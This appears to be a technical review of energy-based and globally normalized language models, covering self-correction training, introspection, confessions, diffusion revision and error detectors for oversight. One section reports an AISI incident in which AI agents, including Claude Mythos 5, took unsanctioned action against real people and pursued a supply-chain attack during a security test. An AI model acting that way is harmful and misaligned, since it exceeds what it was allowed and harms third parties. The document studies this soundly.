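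Their own remedy counts against any strong version of that claim. They trained Qwen3-8B on biased answers paired with corrected ones, and it still wrote one token at a time through a softmax. Before training, asking the model to correct itself lowered its average score on eight tests from 77.5 to 64.0. After the final round of training, the same request raised the score from 81.7 to 82.1. On 1,000 questions with no planted bias, wrong answers fell from 89 to 26. Some of this improvement may come from familiarity, since the training examples came from the same set of questions as this last test. The gain from self-correction was also small, and the training mostly kept the request from lowering the model's scores.

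### Training on mistakes and their corrections

If models rarely correct themselves because their training data contains few corrections, adding more should help. Tsui counted words such as "wait" and "hold on" in fine-tuning datasets. The median example contained none in five datasets for non-reasoning models. In two large datasets of reasoning-model output, the medians were 30 and 170.

Tsui then fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 5,306 examples from one of the reasoning collections, which reduced the blind spot by 76%. Fewer than 2% of the examples were about mathematics, but the model became better at correcting mathematical errors, apparently because it had learned to correct errors in general.

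The cleanest experiment of this kind is in *Physics of Language Models*, where Ye and colleagues trained models from scratch on artificial school mathematics problems. A program wrote every problem and solution, so the researchers knew where each mistake was. Before each step of a solution, the program inserted a mistake with a fixed probability by starting to define a quantity that couldn't be calculated yet. It then wrote a marker meaning "go back", followed by the correct step. The researchers used the ordinary next-token loss and trained each model on the same total number of tokens, so models that saw mistakes saw fewer problems.

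On one set of problems harder than any in training, a model trained on error-free data reached 78% accuracy, while one trained on data with a 50% chance of a mistake before each step reached 94%. Two methods that left the training data unchanged helped much less. Beam search with up to 32 sequences brought no noticeable gain. In the other method, the model backed up and resampled whenever a detector trained on its activations flagged a step. This raised accuracy only to about 80%, though a perfect detector would have helped far more.

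A model trained on many mistakes does not necessarily learn to make them. Suppose a step has two right continuations and eight wrong ones, and half the examples begin with a wrong one. If each half is spread evenly, each right continuation has a probability of 25% and each wrong one about 6%, so a model that favours the most likely tokens will still choose a right one. When the chance of a mistake in the data was 20%, the trained model went back fewer than 0.3 times per problem on average. It was unnecessary to exclude the mistakes from the loss so that the model learned only from the corrections.

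The timing of training on corrected mistakes mattered. When a model had already trained on error-free solutions, fine-tuning a small number of added parameters on corrected mistakes did not teach it to correct itself. Retraining the whole network did, but required about as much data as the original training. The failure of light fine-tuning seems to conflict with Tsui's result, which came from the same kind of fine-tuning. One possible reason is that Llama's original training data probably contained some corrections, while the original data for Ye and colleagues' model contained none. The measures also differed, since Tsui tested recovery from planted errors and Ye and colleagues tested overall accuracy.

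Ye and colleagues changed the data but kept the softmax, the loss and the generation method the same, so the failure to correct these mistakes came from the data, not from normalization. However, the mistakes in the experiment were all local. The prefix already shows that a quantity can't be calculated yet, and the correction follows immediately. The experiment doesn't show whether the same training would teach a model to return to a false line that looked acceptable until twenty lines later.

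### Disowning words and confessing

Besides correcting an error, a model might report that something in its reply is wrong or unintended. Lindsey (2026), a researcher at Anthropic, tested a narrow form of this in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, which first appeared in 2025. Lindsey planted an out-of-place word, "bread", as the model's reply, and in its next turn the model said the word was an accident. But when Lindsey also inserted a vector representing "bread" into the model's activations before the planted reply, the model accepted the word as intentional.

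The text was the same in both runs, so the model's answer depended on its earlier activations as well as the text. The effect was strongest in Claude Opus 4 and 4.1. But the test concerns where a word came from, not whether it is true. If a model writes 418 on its own, its earlier activations presumably fit that number, so the model may not disown it even if it is wrong. The result also makes tests with planted errors harder to interpret, because a model that can tell a planted line from its own may treat the two differently.

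In a related test, Lindsey inserted a concept into a model's activations and asked whether the model noticed anything. The Transformer news article *Claude can identify its ‘intrusive thoughts’* reports that Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded in about 20% of trials. Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the test with large open models. These models could often detect that something was unusual but couldn't identify the concept, and they tended to name a common, concrete one instead. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reports no false alarms across a variety of prompts and finds that the ability to detect inserted concepts emerges in the training that follows pretraining. Models use a softmax both before and after that training, so normalization can't explain why the ability is missing at first.

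OpenAI has experimented with training models to write a broader kind of report, called a confession. After answering, the model writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions, and a grader rewards this account only for honesty. Admitting to a shortcut does not reduce the reward for the answer, so the model has less incentive to conceal one. Confessions can reveal information the model already has, but a model that has not detected the error in 17 × 24 = 418 can omit it from an honest confession.

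### Harmful actions in a security test

A mistake can also be an action instead of a statement. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes a July 2026 case from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. During a routine cybersecurity test, AI agents took unsanctioned action against real people and organizations. The agents had access to the open internet, and the institute had turned off some safety filters.

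AISI's follow-up that October, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*, examined why one of the models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5, pursued a supply-chain attack, which targets software that other people rely on. The attack alone doesn't show whether the model failed to recognize the harm or recognized it and went ahead. Asking a model about the same action in a separate conversation can help distinguish these possibilities.

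Nothing in the incident links the attack to normalization. A next-token model can label an action harmful using the same softmax it uses to carry the action out, and a globally normalized model could also correctly label an action harmful and still take it.

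## Models that score or revise whole sequences

Researchers have built several kinds of models that score a whole text or can change tokens they have already written. Only some of these models normalize over whole sequences, and some that are called energy-based still normalize one token at a time.

### Global training and large vocabularies

Andor and colleagues trained their parser globally by summing over the sequences in a beam instead of all possible sequences. A parser chooses from a short list of actions at each step, and most sentences have one right analysis, so a small beam can hold many of the strongest wrong analyses. A language model chooses among tens of thousands of tokens, and most prompts have a vast number of good continuations, so a beam of 32 sequences would cover a tiny part of the sum over all possible sequences.

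Beam training also loses the main advantage of teacher forcing, speed. The beam depends on the model's current scores, so the program has to build it one token at a time for every training text and rebuild it when the scores change.

Exact global training is much less practical. *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text Generation* (Deng, Bakhtin and colleagues, 2020) used a vocabulary of 50,096 tokens and continuations of 40 tokens, which gives a global normalizer with about 10<sup>188</sup> terms. Training can replace this sum with samples from the model, but drawing them also takes a lot of computation. Gibbs sampling, a standard method, redraws one token at a time given all the others. With a large network, it would need one pass for every vocabulary entry at every position, or about two million passes to redraw a 40-token text once. A model trained this way would learn from far less text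 in the same time.

### Residual energy models

Deng and colleagues instead start from an ordinary trained language model and leave it unchanged. A second network reads the prompt and the finished continuation *x* and outputs an energy, which adjusts the language model's probability:

$$P(x \mid \text{prompt}) = \frac{P_{LM}(x \mid \text{prompt}) \; e^{-E(\text{prompt},\, x)}}{Z(\text{prompt})}$$

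The model is called a residual energy model because the energy only has to correct the language model's errors. It is globally normalized because *Z* sums over all possible continuations.

Noise-contrastive estimation trains the energy without computing *Z*. The second network learns to tell real continuations from ones the language model wrote, using 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*E*</sup>) as the probability that a text is real. Suppose people write a certain continuation three times as often as the language model does. In an equal mix of real and generated texts, the best possible classifier gives it a 75% chance of being real, which corresponds to an energy of −log 3, or about −1.1. The factor *e*<sup>−*E*</sup> is then 3, which exactly corrects the language model's probability. With a perfect classifier, *Z* equals one.

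If the model repeats the myth about the Great Wall as often as people do, the correction factor is one, so the energy does not lower the myth's probability.

To generate text, Deng and colleagues draw 10,000 continuations from the language model and pick one with probability proportional to *e*<sup>−*E*</sup>. The table shows their perplexity results on news text (lower is better). The ranges are estimated bounds, because the exact perplexity would require *Z*.

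| Model | Parameters | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|
| Base language model | 203 million | 17.57 |
| Larger next-token model | 408 million | 15.74 |
| Base model with an energy network that reads left to right | 406 million | 15.57–15.58 |
| Base model with an energy network that reads in both directions | 328 million | 14.61–14.64 |

Adding a left-to-right energy network helped little more than enlarging the next-token model. On a collection of novels, both scored about 17.0, although the energy network did better with deeper language models (about 17.5 against 18.2). Most of the improvement on news came from reading in both directions. A next-token model can't do that while predicting, because its input would include the token it has to predict, but a network that scores finished text can.

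Human raters gave a similar ranking. Over 333 news prompts, they preferred the bidirectional version to the larger next-token model 58% of the time, and preferred the left-to-right version to that same model 50% of the time. They preferred real text to the best energy model's output 55% of the time.

The method can only choose among texts that the language model proposes. If a correct proof has a probability of one in a million, 10,000 samples have about a 1% chance of including it. The classifier may also learn the quirks of machine text instead of the qualities of good text, since either is enough to tell machine text from human text. Deng and colleagues warn that this is likely when the base model is weak. A companion paper, *Residual Energy-Based Models for Text* (2020), found that classifiers could easily identify text from the best language models of the time, though less well when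 the test conditions differed greatly from those in training.

Adding the same constant to all the logits at one step doesn't change the softmax probabilities. *Your Autoregressive Generative Model Can be Better* (2022) uses this freedom to define an energy inside a next-token model, without a second network, and trains it alongside the usual probabilities. The paper reports less exposure bias and more coherent output on two language tasks and one vision task. This constant can therefore carry a learned score, contrary to premise 4 of the argument against next-token normalization.

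### One candidate token at a time

Training a residual energy model requires complete texts from the language model, which are slow to generate. Klein, in *MonArc*, avoids this by applying the energy to single tokens:

$$p(v \mid \text{prefix}) = \frac{p_{LM}(v \mid \text{prefix}) \; e^{\phi(\text{prefix},\, v)}}{Z(\text{prefix})}$$

Here a higher *φ* means a better fit. Although MonArc uses an energy, it is locally normalized because *Z* sums only over candidate next tokens. The model draws several candidates, passes each through the network as if it had already written it, and uses the resulting scores to choose one. After "17 × 24 =", for example, the network can process "418" as part of its input before committing to it. This may help the model catch a local error, but it can't lower the probability of an earlier token.

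Klein's training loss equals the ordinary next-token loss plus *Z* − log *Z*, where *Z* is the normalizer. The added term is smallest when *Z* is one, so training pushes *Z* towards one. The program doesn't have to sum over the vocabulary to train the energy. It needs only one wrong candidate per position, and it can draw all of them in a single pass.

In a test on 50 billion tokens of web text, a MonArc model with 163 million parameters needed about half as much data as an ordinary model to reach the same loss. But for the same amount of data, training took 2.3 times as long on short texts and up to four times as long on long ones, so the two models used about the same amount of computation. In a second test, Klein added the energy to a trained model with 430 million parameters. Training it on another 10 billion tokens clearly lowered the loss, while continued ordinary training lowered it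 very little. Klein ran no reasoning tests, but suggests that MonArc could be a good starting point for models that judge individual steps of a solution.

### Energy-Based Transformers

The best-known recent attempt to build a language model around an energy is by Gladstone, Nanduru and colleagues (2025), in *Energy-Based Transformers are Scalable Learners and Thinkers*. An ordinary transformer computes its next-token probabilities in one pass. An Energy-Based Transformer starts with a random guess at those probabilities and feeds the guess into the network along with the prefix. The network outputs one number, the energy of that combination. The program then calculates how a small change in the guess would change the energy, and moves the guess downhill:

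$$\hat{y}_{i+1} = \hat{y}_i - \alpha \, \nabla_{\hat{y}} E(\text{prefix}, \hat{y}_i)$$

The step size *α* sets how far the prediction moves at each step. After two or three steps, training compares the result with the actual next token, using the usual next-token loss, and adjusts the network so that descending the energy leads closer to that token. This training doesn't need generated texts as negative examples.

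Energy-Based Transformers assign an energy to a prefix paired with one prediction of the next token. They finish each prediction independently of the others and turn it into probabilities that sum to one over the vocabulary. Later text doesn't change the probability of a token already written. The models are therefore locally normalized, so the theorems about global normalization give no reason to expect an advantage from them. Any gain must come from the additional computation or from the way they are trained.

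With two descent steps, training takes about 6.7 times as many arithmetic operations as it does for an ordinary transformer of the same size. Training an ordinary transformer with *N* parameters takes about 6*N* operations per token, while each descent step takes about 20*N*. A descent step takes more because the program has to differentiate through a calculation that already contains a derivative, and because the network processes the guesses along with the text.

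Gladstone and colleagues claim that their models make up for this as they grow. As they added training data, the loss fell up to 35% faster than an ordinary transformer's. The advantage was slight when they varied the number of parameters or the total computation. They tested models of up to 800 million parameters. Their prediction that Energy-Based Transformers would outperform ordinary transformers at the size of commercial models assumes that the trends hold for a thousand times more data and parameters. They acknowledge that small differences in the training setup can change such trends.

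Gladstone and colleagues also tested whether a trained model would do better if it took more descent steps and chose the lowest-energy guess from several. This lowered perplexity by as much as 29% on text unlike the training data, while the ordinary transformer gained nothing from repeated passes. But the comparison left out written reasoning, the usual way for a language model to spend more computation on a problem, because models this small don't benefit from it. On a bracket-matching task, the benefit of choosing among guesses grew with training, from 4–8% to 10–14%, but they did not see this growth on their other benchmarks. In less trained models, choosing from ten guesses was sometimes worse than choosing from two, probably because a larger set was more likely to include a bad guess with low energy.

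In one comparison with identical training setups, the Energy-Based Transformer did slightly worse on the training distribution, with a perplexity of 33.4 against 31.4, but better on three of four other tasks. On school mathematics, its perplexity was 43.3 against 49.6. Perplexity here measures how well the models predict the text of problems and solutions, and the models were too small to solve many of the problems.

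Results from other fields give some reason for caution about the size of the benefit. Dai and Du compare two designs for diffusion models, which generate data such as images by gradually removing noise. One design computes an energy and differentiates it to get the direction of improvement, while the other predicts that direction directly. So far, the energy design has matched the other's sample quality but not exceeded it. Gladstone and colleagues also found that their models produced blurred pictures when a caption had many valid images, because training gives the energy a single minimum around the average. A paragraph also has many valid versions, so the same training could run into this problem on complete texts.

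Logical Intelligence's 2026 statement about Kona, its energy-based system, reports no experiments, so it provides no evidence of how such a system compares with a next-token model given the same data and computation.

### Reinforcement learning as training on a whole-sequence score

Ordinary post-training already uses scores for whole sequences. A next-token model acts one token at a time, as *Distributional Reinforcement Learning for Energy-Based Sequential Models* (2019) points out, but in reinforcement learning the reward usually applies to the complete answer. Developers often add a penalty for drifting from the original model, and the objective for an answer *y* becomes

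$$\max_{\pi} \; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(y)] - \beta \, \text{KL}(\pi, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Here *r* is the reward, *π* is the model in training, *π*<sub>ref</sub> is the original model, and *β* sets the strength of the penalty. Tan and Hong (2025), in *A Theoretical Lens for RL-Tuned Language Models via Energy-Based Models*, give the solution:

$$\pi^*(y) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \; e^{r(y)/\beta}}{Z}$$

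Substituting this formula into the objective gives *β* log *Z* minus *β* times the KL divergence between *π* and *π*\*. The first term doesn't depend on *π*, and the divergence is never negative, so the objective is highest when *π* equals *π*\*. *π*\* has the same form as a residual energy model, with the reward divided by *β* as the negative energy and a normalizer that sums over all possible answers.

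For example, suppose the original model answers "418" to 17 × 24 with probability 0.9 and "408" with probability 0.1. The reward is 1 for the right answer and 0 for the wrong one, and *β* is 0.25. The optimal model multiplies the right answer's weight by *e*⁴, or about 54.6, which raises it from 0.1 to 5.46, while the wrong answer's weight stays at 0.9. Dividing by the sum of the two weights gives the right answer a probability of 0.86. If the model writes one digit at a time, the probability of 0 after the first 4 rises from 0.1 to 0.86, and the model still uses the same softmax function.

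Training thus distils a whole-sequence score into next-token probabilities. Dai and Du describe fine-tuning as searching for good answers during training instead of for every new prompt. They show that direct preference optimization, which trains on pairs of better and worse answers, aims at the same kind of optimum. The unknown normalizer is the same for both answers to a prompt, so it cancels when the method compares them.

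Next-token probabilities can represent this optimum, but training only approximates it, especially when the reward depends on a hard problem such as satisfiability. If two solutions earn the same reward, the optimum keeps their relative probabilities from the original model, even if one is elegant and the other contains a false line. Without the penalty, any model that produces only the highest-rewarded answers is optimal.

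Tan and Hong apply the same framework to self-correction, treating it as a series of moves from one answer to another. Under their assumptions, repeated correction brings the answers closer to a fixed distribution that favours good ones. But that distribution also favours answers that were common in the original training data, so a popular myth could persist through any number of revisions.

### Matching whole completions

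Reinforcement learning needs a way to score answers, and most text has none. For ordinary essays and raw code without tests, developers usually fall back on next-token training. Jelassi and colleagues propose energy-based fine-tuning, which trains a model on its own output without a reward. In the blog post *Energy-Based Fine-Tuning*, Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026) add that even where a reward exists, it shows whether the model's code was correct but not how.

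The method makes a frozen copy of the model before training. For each prefix *c*, the model in training writes several short completions. The frozen copy reads each completion, and the program collects activations from a quarter, half and three quarters of the way through its layers. Together these form a list of features *φ*. Training reduces the squared distance between the average features of the model's completions *ŷ* and those of real completions *y*:

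$$\mathcal{L} = \mathbb{E}_{c} \left\| \, \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y}}[\phi(c, \hat{y})] - \mathbb{E}_{y}[\phi(c, y)] \, \right\|^2$$

In practice, each completion gets a reward for having features similar to those of the real text, minus a penalty for being too similar to the model's other completions. The penalty keeps the model from producing the same safe completion every time.

The main experiments on code used Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small open model. The table shows the share of programming problems solved with greedy decoding, the share solved within 16 sampled attempts, and the average next-token loss on held-out data.

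| Training | Greedy | Within 16 attempts | Next-token loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48.4% | 71.5% | 0.338 |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 48.3% | 72.8% | 0.289 |
| Reinforcement learning with unit tests | 53.5% | 75.2% | 0.774 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8% | 77.1% | 0.207 |

Energy-based fine-tuning slightly outperformed reinforcement learning on these measures without using any tests. But reinforcement learning did better on single sampled attempts (52.9% against 51.0%) when it started from a model that had already had ordinary fine-tuning. On raw code without tests, where reinforcement learning wasn't possible, energy-based fine-tuning raised greedy accuracy to 54.8%, compared with 50.4% for ordinary fine-tuning.

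The lower next-token loss is surprising because ordinary fine-tuning minimizes that loss directly. Jelassi and colleagues suggest that their objective approximates a whole-sequence version of the same loss when the model is already close to the data. They gave all the methods two passes through the data, but each update takes longer with energy-based fine-tuning because the model has to generate text, so the comparison doesn't show which method does better with the same amount of computation.

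The training completions were only eight tokens long. The improvement persisted in longer output, but eight tokens are far too few to contain a contradiction between the second line of a proof and the last. It is also unclear how much the features reflect meaning, since a frozen network with random weights did only modestly worse.

The method's name comes from a theoretical result. With a penalty for drifting from the original model, the optimum would again be the original probability multiplied by an exponential factor, this time based on the features. Jelassi and colleagues left that penalty out of their experiments. The method also never learns an explicit energy function, so training produces an ordinary next-token model with no separate score to inspect.

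### Sampling from sharpened sequences

A whole-sequence score can also improve a model's output without any training. Karan and Du raise the probability of each complete text to a power and sample from the resulting distribution. Exact sampling requires the global normalizer, so they sample approximately with Markov chain Monte Carlo, which repeatedly proposes a change to the text and accepts or rejects it.

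Suppose the sampler erases the end of a text and lets the model write a new one. To sharpen to the fourth power, it accepts the new text with probability

$$\min\left(1, \left[\frac{p(\text{new text})}{p(\text{old text})}\right]^{3}\right)$$

The exponent is three because drawing the new ending from the model already accounts for one power. A more probable text always replaces the old one, and one half as probable replaces it one time in eight. The normalizer cancels because the rule uses only the ratio of the two probabilities.

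Karan and Du report that a model without post-training, sampled this way, did about as well on reasoning tasks as the same kind of model after reinforcement learning, and sometimes better. The probabilities come from an ordinary next-token model, so training with teacher forcing had already made them good enough to rank whole solutions usefully. The result fits evidence cited by Gladstone and colleagues that reinforcement learning mainly raises the probability of reasoning patterns the base model already has.

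The computation moves from training to generation, because the model generates many passages that the sampler then rejects. *Sample Where You Struggle* (2026) uses entropy, a measure of how spread out the next-token probabilities are, to guide the sampling. If the model assigns a higher probability to a false answer than to the right one, sharpening makes the false answer even more likely.

### Diffusion models that rewrite tokens

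Masked diffusion language models start with a row of blanks and predict a token for every position at once, using all the visible tokens on both sides. At each step they fill in the positions where they are most confident, rather than working from left to right, until no blanks remain. The usual procedure never changes a token once it is in place, although the network makes a new prediction for that position at every step.

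Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) use these predictions in *Revise, Don't Freeze*. Their sampler, D3IM, reevaluates every position at every step and keeps only the most confident predictions. A token already in place can stay, become blank again or be replaced by a different token. This requires no extra network or passes.

On its own, the new sampler made LLaDA-8B, an open diffusion model, perform worse. When the model had placed a wrong token with high confidence, it predicted the same token again 70.1% of the time and the right one only 9.2% of the time. The visible tokens in its training had always come from real text, so it had never had to detect wrong ones. This is a form of exposure bias, in a model that doesn't write from left to right.

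Yu and colleagues then trained the model on its own errors. They hid parts of a text, let the model fill in some of the gaps, left its most confident guesses in place, and trained it to recover the original text. The training, called SCOPE, took about 20 minutes on one graphics processor. Afterwards the model kept a wrong token 17.0% of the time and restored the right one 50.2% of the time. The next table shows the percentage of problems solved with 64 steps on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

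| Model | Tokens stay fixed | Tokens can change |
|---|---|---|
| Original LLaDA-8B | 55.3 | 48.0 |
| After training on its own errors | 52.8 | 68.3 |

Neither the sampler nor the training helped by itself. A model that continued standard training for as long, without training on its own errors, scored 46.2% with the new sampler, so the extra training time can't explain the gain. With 256 steps, the model with both the sampler and the training reached 73.8%, compared with 55.3% for the original model with the sampler.

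A smaller experiment on 200 problems shows that the damage came from overwriting tokens directly. The original model solved 47.0% of the problems when it could do this, but 63.0% when it could only turn tokens back into blanks. Blanking a token may help because the model then has to predict it without its earlier guess as input.

The programming results were mixed. With 64 steps, accuracy rose from 14.0% to 29.3% on one set of problems and from 20.4% to 30.8% on another. But with 256 steps, the original model with its fixed tokens scored higher on the second set, at 39.2% against 36.6%. Even the best score on school mathematics was slightly below what GPT-3.5, a next-token model, scored in the 2023 study by Huang and colleagues.

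### Revision without global normalization

A diffusion model that can revise its text still uses a softmax at every position, so the probabilities of the candidate tokens there sum to one. It has no score for the text as a whole. A system can revise text without global normalization, and vice versa.

| Method | Probabilities sum to one over | Can it change tokens already written? |
|---|---|---|
| Residual energy model | Whole continuations | No, it chooses among finished texts |
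| Sharpened sampling | Whole sequences | Yes, until sampling ends |
| MonArc and Energy-Based Transformers | Next tokens | No |
| Reinforcement learning and energy-based fine-tuning | Next tokens | No, but the model can write a correction |
| Masked diffusion with D3IM | Tokens at each position | Yes |

Premise 2, that later evidence can't lower the probability of what the model has already written, doesn't hold for models that revise their text. In the proof that calls *n* even in its second line and concludes in its last that *n* is 15, a diffusion model can predict the second line again with the last line as part of its input. "Even" can then become less probable and be replaced by "odd". But the model might equally keep "even" and change the 15. Each prediction depends on the rest of the text, including any errors in it, and no overall score determines which of the two consistent versions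 is better.

Tan and Hong describe 2024 work by Xu and colleagues that added an energy, a score for the whole sequence, at each step of a diffusion language model. This closed the perplexity gap with next-token models and kept much of the speed that comes from predicting many tokens at once.

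## Whether a whole-sequence score would help oversight

An overseer is anyone who has to decide whether to rely on a model's output, such as a user checking a calculation or a company monitoring a coding agent. Perplexity can't tell an overseer whether a particular answer is wrong. A useful error signal would have to:

1. track truth, not how typical the text is
2. be partly independent of the process that produced the answer
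3. show where the error is
4. stay informative when developers train a model against it
5. be cheap enough to run on ordinary output.

### Typical text and true text

An energy-based model that learns from web text by maximizing likelihood has the same optimum as a next-token model. If three texts say that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon for every one that denies it, both models at the optimum make the myth three times as probable as the denial. The energy-based model therefore gives the myth an energy log 3, or about 1.1, lower than the denial's.

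Other training targets give the energy a different meaning. Blondel and colleagues note that developers often train such scores on pairs of answers where people preferred one, or on graded answers. A program that checks answers can also serve as the score directly. A network trained on preferences learns what raters like, which may include a confident tone, while one trained on grades for correctness learns to recognize right answers, as far as the grades are accurate. A next-token model can learn from the same grades, so the training target matters more here than the normalization.

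The target also determines whether a score means anything on its own. Likelihood training fixes an energy only up to a constant for each prompt, because adding 5 to the energy of every possible answer leaves their probabilities unchanged. The usual training on preferences also leaves this constant undetermined, since its loss depends only on the difference between the energies of two answers to one prompt. Such scores can rank several drafts, but an overseer with a single answer has no threshold to compare its score with. Training on answers marked right or wrong supplies a threshold if the network uses 1/(1 + *e*<sup>*E*</sup>) as the probability that an answer with energy *E* is right.

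### What the logits of an ordinary model contain

Some researchers try to read an energy from an existing language model instead of training a new one. The next-token loss limits what they can find because it depends only on the next-token probabilities. Adding a constant to all the logits at one step leaves the loss unchanged, and the constant can differ between prefixes. The training data therefore determine the differences between the logits at a step, but not their overall level.

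Blondel and colleagues' conversion recovers an immediate score *s* for each token by subtracting the look-ahead value *V* of the new prefix from the token's logit. The last token has no look-ahead value to subtract. Over an answer *y* to a prompt *x*, the scores add up to

$$\sum_t s_t = \sum_t \big[\, q_t - V_t \,\big] + V(x) = \log p(y \mid x) + V(x)$$

Here *q<sub>t</sub>* is the logit of token *t* and *V<sub>t</sub>* is the log of the local normalizer at that step. A token's log-probability is its logit minus the log normalizer at its step. The conversion subtracts every log normalizer except the first, *V(x)*, so the recovered energy equals the answer's log-probability plus *V(x)*. Because *V(x)* depends only on the prompt, the recovered energy gives exactly the same ranking of two answers to the same question as the ordinary log-probability.

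The scores of individual tokens are less reliable than their sum. In the earlier example with four sequences, the recovered scores in ba are 0 for b and 3 for a. If we add 10 to both logits after b, the scores become −10 and 13. The total is still 3 and no probability changes, but an overseer looking for the faulty step would now blame the b.

This identity limits the claim by Li, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Generalist Reward Models*, that any model trained on next-token prediction already contains a powerful general reward model. They prove that its reward is equivalent to one learned by offline inverse reinforcement learning, which infers an expert's goals from recorded behaviour. *LC-ERD* (2026) uses the same connection and goes further, describing the recovered reward as a measure of the data's "logical consistency". But the reward ranks complete answers to one prompt by their log-probability,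 which can be high for a popular fallacy.

The survey *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) notes that the proof assumes the training texts are near-optimal expert demonstrations. Web text does not meet this assumption if the aim is to write only true statements. The recovered reward may still be useful when a strong model is used to score a weaker model's answers, because the stronger model's probabilities may reflect better knowledge.

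### Detectors that read the logits

The training loss leaves the level of the logits free, but the level a real network produces could still be related to its errors. *Semantic Energy* (Ma, Pan and colleagues, 2025) tested this on factual questions. It started from semantic entropy, which samples several answers, groups those with the same meaning and measures how widely the model's probability is spread over the groups. If all the answers mean the same thing, semantic entropy is zero and the method treats the answer as reliable. But among the questions from a Chinese dataset to which the open model Qwen3-8B gave the same answer every time, that answer was wrong in about 44% of cases.

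Semantic Energy keeps the groups but replaces the probabilities with raw logits. It takes the negative logit of each token the model wrote and averages these values over the tokens and the answers in a group. The table shows AUROCs for telling right answers from wrong ones. The last column covers only questions where all the sampled answers agreed, for which semantic entropy always scores 0.50.

| Model | Questions | Semantic entropy | Semantic Energy | Semantic Energy, all answers agree |
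|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | Chinese | 0.72 | 0.76 | 0.67 |
| Qwen3-8B | English | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.62 |
| ERNIE-21B | Chinese | 0.77 | 0.80 | 0.59 |
| ERNIE-21B | English | 0.75 | 0.81 | 0.66 |

Semantic Energy did better in every comparison, but it would still let many errors through. In the most favourable case, a threshold that accepted 95% of the right answers also accepted 64% of the wrong ones. If 300 of 1,000 answers were wrong, an overseer using that threshold would accept 856 answers, 191 of them wrong.

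A token's logit equals its log-probability plus the log of the normalizer at that step, so Semantic Energy combines log-probability with the free level. Semantic entropy was the only baseline, so the experiment doesn't show whether average log-probability would have done as well. Ma and colleagues assume that the normalizer is the same at every step, but Goyal and colleagues found that its logarithm varied widely in their translation model. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that logits aren't strictly energies, and think they behave like energies only because of how training starts and because regularization discourages extreme parameters.

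In *Spilled Energy in Large Language Models*, Minut, Dewidar and Masi (2026) define spilled energy as the difference between each token's logit and the log normalizer at the next step. This is the same quantity as the immediate score in Blondel and colleagues' conversion, apart from its sign, which the paper doesn't use consistently. Minut and colleagues argue that the difference should be zero by the chain rule, and that a large difference therefore suggests an error.

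The chain rule doesn't require spilled energy to be zero, because it holds whatever the level of the logits. For any language model, we could add a constant to the logits after each prefix so that spilled energy is zero at every step, without changing any probability. Minut and colleagues say that nothing in the architecture or the loss forces spilled energy to be zero. If spilled energy detects errors, it does so through the log-probability it contains or through logit levels that training happened to produce.

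They tested it on nine benchmarks, including trivia, mathematics and film reviews. The table gives average AUROCs for Llama 3 8B after instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests.

| Signal | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is true | 0.51 |
| Raw logit of the answer | 0.55 |
| Probe, averaged over training on each of the nine benchmarks | 0.64 |
| Log normalizer alone | 0.66 |
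| Spilled energy | 0.73 |
| Probe trained on the same benchmark as the test | 0.86 |

Spilled energy needs no training and did better than probes tested on unfamiliar kinds of questions. A probe trained on the same benchmark it was tested on beat spilled energy on five of the nine benchmarks. Spilled energy's scores ranged from 0.93 on one set of questions to 0.48 on film reviews, which is no better than guessing. As with Semantic Energy, the comparison leaves out the ordinary log-probability of the answer, so we can't tell how much the change in level contributes.

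The log normalizer cancels from every next-token probability, so on its own it is a cleaner test of whether the level carries information. Its average score of 0.66 is some further evidence against premise 4, that a model does not represent what its output probabilities cannot express. But the signal is hard to use, because an overseer would have to know in advance whether a high or a low value indicates an error. On film reviews, the log normalizer scored 0.86 when Minut and colleagues took its highest value over the answer's tokens and 0.14 when they took its lowest. These scores sum to one, as they would if the two rules ranked the answers in opposite orders.

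To find an error, spilled energy also needs a second language model to pick out the exact words of the answer first, because punctuation and the first words of sentences set off false alarms. Restricting the measurement to the answer's words improved the average result by about 24%. This works for short answers like "Rome" or "120", but in a long proof, most of the difficulty is in finding the words that matter.

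*Resolving Action Bottleneck* (He, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) provides another example of a signal that disappears in an average over the whole text. It studied agents that reason in writing before each move in a puzzle game, using the negative log normalizer of a frozen model as the energy of each token. In one game, average energy over the full response had almost no correlation with how much the agent's success varied between attempts. Average energy over the moves alone, which made up 4% of the text, had a correlation of 0.54. Variable success indicates a difficult position rather than a specific mistake, so this isn't a test of error detection. It does suggest that a single score for a long text can hide the signal from the few tokens that matter.

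*HalluField* (2025), another paper on detectors, reports that its energy and entropy measures are higher for false answers in three small models, but how well they separate true from false depends on the sampling temperature. *D²HScore* (2025) compares its own method with existing ones, including the average negative log normalizer.

A detector can also do well without the free level. *Entropy Distribution as a Fingerprint for Hallucinations in Generative Models* (Villani, Deshpande and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that combines the average and maximum entropy of the next-token probabilities over an answer. Entropy depends only on the normalized probabilities. Across eight question-answering benchmarks and ten models, this one-pass method showed no statistically significant difference from methods that sample several answers. Reading an energy from the logits is therefore not the only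 way to detect errors with little compute, and the evidence doesn't show that it is the best.

### A dedicated score for the finished answer

*Why is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin, Lin and colleagues, 2025) compares two ways to score an answer, using the same starting model, training data and loss for both. The first trains a network to judge the finished answer. The network processes the prompt and the complete answer, and a single list of weights converts its final activations into a score, much as a probe does. The second computes the score from token probabilities, as the log of the ratio of the answer's probability under the trained model to its probability under the original model.

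In a controlled test, researchers trained both versions to prefer answers that agreed with a statement over answers that disagreed with it. Both ranked the original answers perfectly. When the researchers reworded the answers without changing their meaning, the dedicated score was still right every time, but the score based on token probabilities was right only about 2% of the time. Guessing would have been right 50% of the time, so training had led the token-based score to rank reworded answers with the wrong meaning higher.

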